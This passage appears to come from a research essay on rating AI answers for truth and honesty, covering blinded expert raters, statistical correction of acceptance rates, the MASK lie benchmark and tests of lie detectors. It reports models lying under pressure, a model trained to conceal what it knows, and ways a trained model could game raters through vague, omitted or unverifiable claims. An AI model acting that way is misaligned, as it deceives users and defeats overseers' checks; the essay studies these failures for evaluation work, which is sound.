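Some researchers already have experts write down what an AI's work should cover before they see it. In *Schematize* (2026), a project on extracting data from legal texts, seven legal advisers who had not seen the AI system's output wrote the questions that the data should answer. The researchers chose this order to reduce confirmation and hindsight bias. It should also help raters notice omissions, because they can check an answer against their own list.

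*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives some reason for raters to lock their first verdict. Three annotators with experience of business-school grading wrote their own marking scheme and graded each answer before they saw an AI judge's version. Their grades correlated only moderately with the AI's (0.54). But after seeing the AI's grades, they called 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. They may have thought different grades could be equally fair, or the AI's grades may have swayed them. Without the locked grades, the researchers would have seen little sign of disagreement.

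Omission is probably the hardest thing to rate. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges tend to miss omissions in clinical notes, and people may trust an answer more when something is missing. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people AI answers in which human checkers had marked some statements as inaccurate. Some versions left those statements out or made them vaguer, for example by changing "Paris in 1950" to "another country in the 1950s". People trusted the AI more with these versions and thought the answers were about as good. The added trust was partly justified, because the missing statements were wrong. But a model might gain trust in the same way by leaving out something true but inconvenient.

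The blind second rating is modeled on the procedure in Houston's firearms section. According to Hundl and colleagues, the laboratory hides the first examiner's notes and conclusions from the second, and a manager reviews both results before the examiners discuss them. Combining independent ratings also helps with AI answers. When Jain and colleagues took a majority vote of about five ratings per sentence, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.6%. Voting works best when raters make different mistakes, so it would correct fewer of the errors caused by polish, which would tend to push all raters in the same direction.

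### Correcting the total

Even raters who follow every step will accept some false claims, but a developer who knows how often they do so can correct the total. Let *p* be the share of claims that are true and *a* the share that raters accept. Let *t* and *f* be the acceptance rates for true and false claims, estimated from the hidden items. Raters accept a mixture of true and false claims, so

$$a = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

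and solving for *p* gives

$$p=\frac{a-f}{t-f}$$

The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges, and it works the same way for human judges. A developer can count "cannot tell" as a rejection, as long as it does so in all three of *a*, *t* and *f*.

In the earlier example of 100 answers, 80 were true. Polish raised the number that raters accepted from 82 to 88, because their false-accept rate rose from 50% to 80%. The correction gives 80% both times:

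$$\frac{0.82-0.5}{0.9-0.5}=0.80 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.88-0.8}{0.9-0.8}=0.80$$

The polished result is much less certain, however, because the formula also divides the random error in *a* by *t* − *f*. Lee and colleagues add the uncertainty in *t* and *f*. If *n* is the number of ordinary ratings, and *m*ₜ and *m*𝒻 are the numbers of true and false hidden items, the 95% margin is roughly

$$\pm\,\frac{1.96}{t-f}\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}+p^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_t}+(1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_f}}$$

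| Answers | Accepted | Corrected | Margin from 1,000 ratings alone | Margin with 170 true and 170 false hidden items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82% | 80% | ±6 points | ±11 points |
| Polished | 88% | 80% | ±20 points | ±43 points |

With a margin of 43 points, the true share could be anything from 37% to 100%. The correction removes bias, but the estimate is still imprecise when raters barely distinguish true claims from false ones. If they accept both equally often, *t* − *f* is zero and the formula is undefined.

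Most of the extra uncertainty for plain answers comes from *t*, because most of the claims are true. The best split of 340 hidden items would be 240 true and 100 false, but this would reduce the margin only slightly, from 11.4 points with an even split to 10.8.

A developer also has to measure *t* and *f* on the same kind of answers whose ratings it wants to correct. Suppose it measures a false-accept rate of 50% on plain answers and then uses this figure for polished ones. The formula gives (0.88 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5), or 95%. The model seems to have improved from 80% to 95%, although its claims are the same. The correction has increased the error from eight points to 15, since the uncorrected figure was 88%.

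Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind with AI judges. Two judges graded biology answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw grades put it 12 to 13 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the same error rates, the false gap grew to 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other.

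Using separate error rates for each model removed this confident mistake but left intervals about 100 points wide. Another method starts from the answers with known marks and uses the judge only to refine the estimate. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points.

People's error rates could also differ between models, especially if one model writes more persuasively, so the hidden items should include recent, expert-checked answers from the model under test. Even then, the correction applies only to totals and doesn't identify which claims are false. This makes it of little use in training, where each answer needs its own reward.

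### What the model holds to be true

Correcting the total gives a better estimate of truthfulness, but even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model was honest. A model can write the correct date to please a user while holding it to be false, so the rater also needs to know what the model holds to be true.

The most direct way to find out what a model believes is to ask it neutrally, as Ren and colleagues did for the MASK benchmark. Each of its 1,500 test cases concerns one checkable statement and includes three neutral questions about it, plus two indirect ones if the answer is yes or no. An AI judge identifies the claim in each reply, and a program compares the model's answer under pressure with its neutral ones. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the researchers record that the model has no belief and don't count a lie. On 150 examples they also labelled by hand, the automated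 result agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time.

Under MASK's rules, a model that answers 1887 six times out of ten might well count as having no belief, in which case its answer about the tower wouldn't be a lie. But "undoubtedly" would still misrepresent how sure it was. MASK also leaves out omissions, so it covers only part of honesty, and raters would have to judge the rest.

Newer models can do much better on MASK than those of early 2025, when Ren and colleagues found lie rates ranging from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3%, but the model it assesses scored only about 45%. (This score is the share of honest replies, so evasive replies lower it too.)

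Some responses that count as lies in MASK may not be attempts to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that models may treat some of the prompts as fiction. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply with "I snap to attention", as if it were writing a scene.

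Prompts can also change what a model treats as true. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Without that prompt, it would have said it was Gemini, so a simple comparison of the two answers would have counted its claim to be Qwen as a lie.

Role-play should matter less for ordinary questions, since someone who asks about the Eiffel Tower isn't asking the model to play a character. But if the user's question is already neutral, asking it again shows only whether the model is consistent. The comparison is more informative when the user's message contains some pressure, such as an opinion that might draw a flattering answer.

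Neutral questions also fail if the model lies in reply. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to treat its users as women and to deny knowing their gender. When a user asked directly, the model said it had no information about gender. But when a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about visiting a bakery, it used feminine word forms, which revealed that it was treating the user as a woman. A case manager should therefore include some indirect questions.

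Researchers have also tried to detect lies from a model's internal activity or from the probabilities it gives to possible replies. Cooney and colleagues tested three such detectors. On models instructed to lie, the detectors' median accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85, where guessing would score 0.5. On 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide something, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

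An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had picked models whose reasoning revealed their lies. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) likewise found that many of the eight detectors they tested failed when a model spoke as a character with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist.

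*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compares two detectors on a model instructed to conceal answers it knows. As the model stated its wrong answers more confidently, the AUC of the detector that used only the model's output fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the AUC of the detector that used its internal activity stayed near 0.95. The second kind of detector could help raters judge confident answers, but the result comes from one small model and one kind of concealment.

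For now, raters have to rely mainly on neutral and indirect questions, which can reveal some dishonesty but can't rule it out. Raters therefore need a "cannot tell" option for honesty as well as for truth.

### Cost and lost information

The protocol is much slower than a preference vote. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study took a median of about two minutes to compare two answers on five criteria. In Jain and colleagues' study, unaided raters checked about 25 sentences an hour, and raters working on harder sentences, mostly with AI help, checked about 14.

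At these speeds, one rater would take 24 to 42 minutes to check an answer with ten claims, not counting time spent on citations or omissions. If two raters each checked 1,000 such answers, they would need roughly 800 to 1,400 hours in total. At £13 an hour, about what the median crowdworker earned in Hosking and colleagues' study, this would cost £10,000 to £18,000. Experts would cost far more, and the developer would also have to pay the case manager.

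Checking can go faster if someone else has already found the evidence. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a session in which a clinician answered 70 items in 58 minutes and could abstain on some of them. Some items asked only whether a quotation supported a stated fact. Someone still has to find the quotations, though, and may choose misleading ones.

The protocol takes too long to use on most training data, but it is practical for evaluation, where a sample is enough. Rating 1,000 claims once each would take 40 to 70 hours. In the example with plain answers, 1,000 ratings gave a margin of 11 points after the developer allowed for uncertainty in the raters' error rates.

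Raters also lose information when they see single claims instead of a whole answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) uses a design that could measure this loss. It runs the same AI judge, with the same instructions, with and without the material that an answer should respect, so that differences in the defects the judge reports can be traced to that material. The same comparison would work with human raters. If showing raters plain claims hides more errors than it exposes, the developer should drop that step.

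### How models differ from fingerprints

A fingerprint doesn't change in response to how examiners work. A model does, if its developer trains it on the ratings. (Forgers also adapt their handwriting to deceive examiners, but a forger doesn't get thousands of practice attempts with a score for each one.)

Training can reward a model for exploiting any gap in the protocol. If raters mark only individual claims, a model can score well by making few claims or vague ones. If "cannot tell" lowers its score less than "false", it can favour claims that nobody can look up. It might also learn to recognise the neutral questions and answer them consistently with its lies.

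A forensic laboratory can rely on its error rates for some time if its methods stay the same. An AI developer would have to measure error rates again after every round of training, with new hidden items, because training can raise the false-accept rate sharply, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

A developer could reduce this problem by using the protocol only to test models and never as a reward. The developer would still choose which versions to release partly by their test results, which creates the same pressure more slowly, so it could also keep some questions and some kinds of hidden error for a final test.

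The comparison with forensic science has another limit. A fingerprint examiner judges whether two patterns have the same source, whereas a judgment of honesty depends on what the model believes. Blinding can make that judgment fairer, but it can't supply the missing evidence about the model's beliefs.

### Cheaper versions

A developer can also use parts of the protocol alone.

| Partial version | Main cost | What it could improve | What it would miss |
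|---|---|---|---|
| Hide names and strip formatting | Almost none | Bias from labels and layout | Length, tone and omission |
| Add hidden items, plain and polished | Writing and checking the items | The overall truth score | Errors in individual ratings; dishonesty |
| Gather evidence first and lock verdicts, for a sample of claims | Two to four minutes per claim | Truth ratings | Overconfidence and omission |
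| Let AI check claims, with people checking the doubtful ones | Building and testing the AI checker | Truth ratings on a large scale | Claims on which the AI is confident but wrong |
| Repeat questions neutrally | Computing time | Detection of some lies and overconfidence | Consistent lies |

Hidden items are probably the best place to start, because they show whether polish affects the developer's own raters. If the raters accept polished false answers about as often as plain ones, there is little reason to set up elaborate blinding. If they accept far more of the polished ones, the developer can try gathering evidence first and use more hidden items to test whether it helps.

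Having AI do most of the checking saves the most work. In Jain and colleagues' study, people had to judge only about one sentence in seven. But this works only if the AI's confidence predicts its errors well, which a developer would have to check for each new model.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Rotem Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for deciding whether an AI can replace a human annotator. Several people rate each item, and the test replaces one of their ratings with the AI's and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. About 100 items are often enough. Across 201 combinations of AI judge and dataset, the judges passed 35% of the time, or 47% when each used the prompting method that suited it best.

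This test measures agreement with people, not accuracy. If the people favour polished answers, an AI judge with the same bias could pass while one without it fails. A developer who wants truth ratings should therefore also compare the AI's verdicts with the known answers to hidden items.
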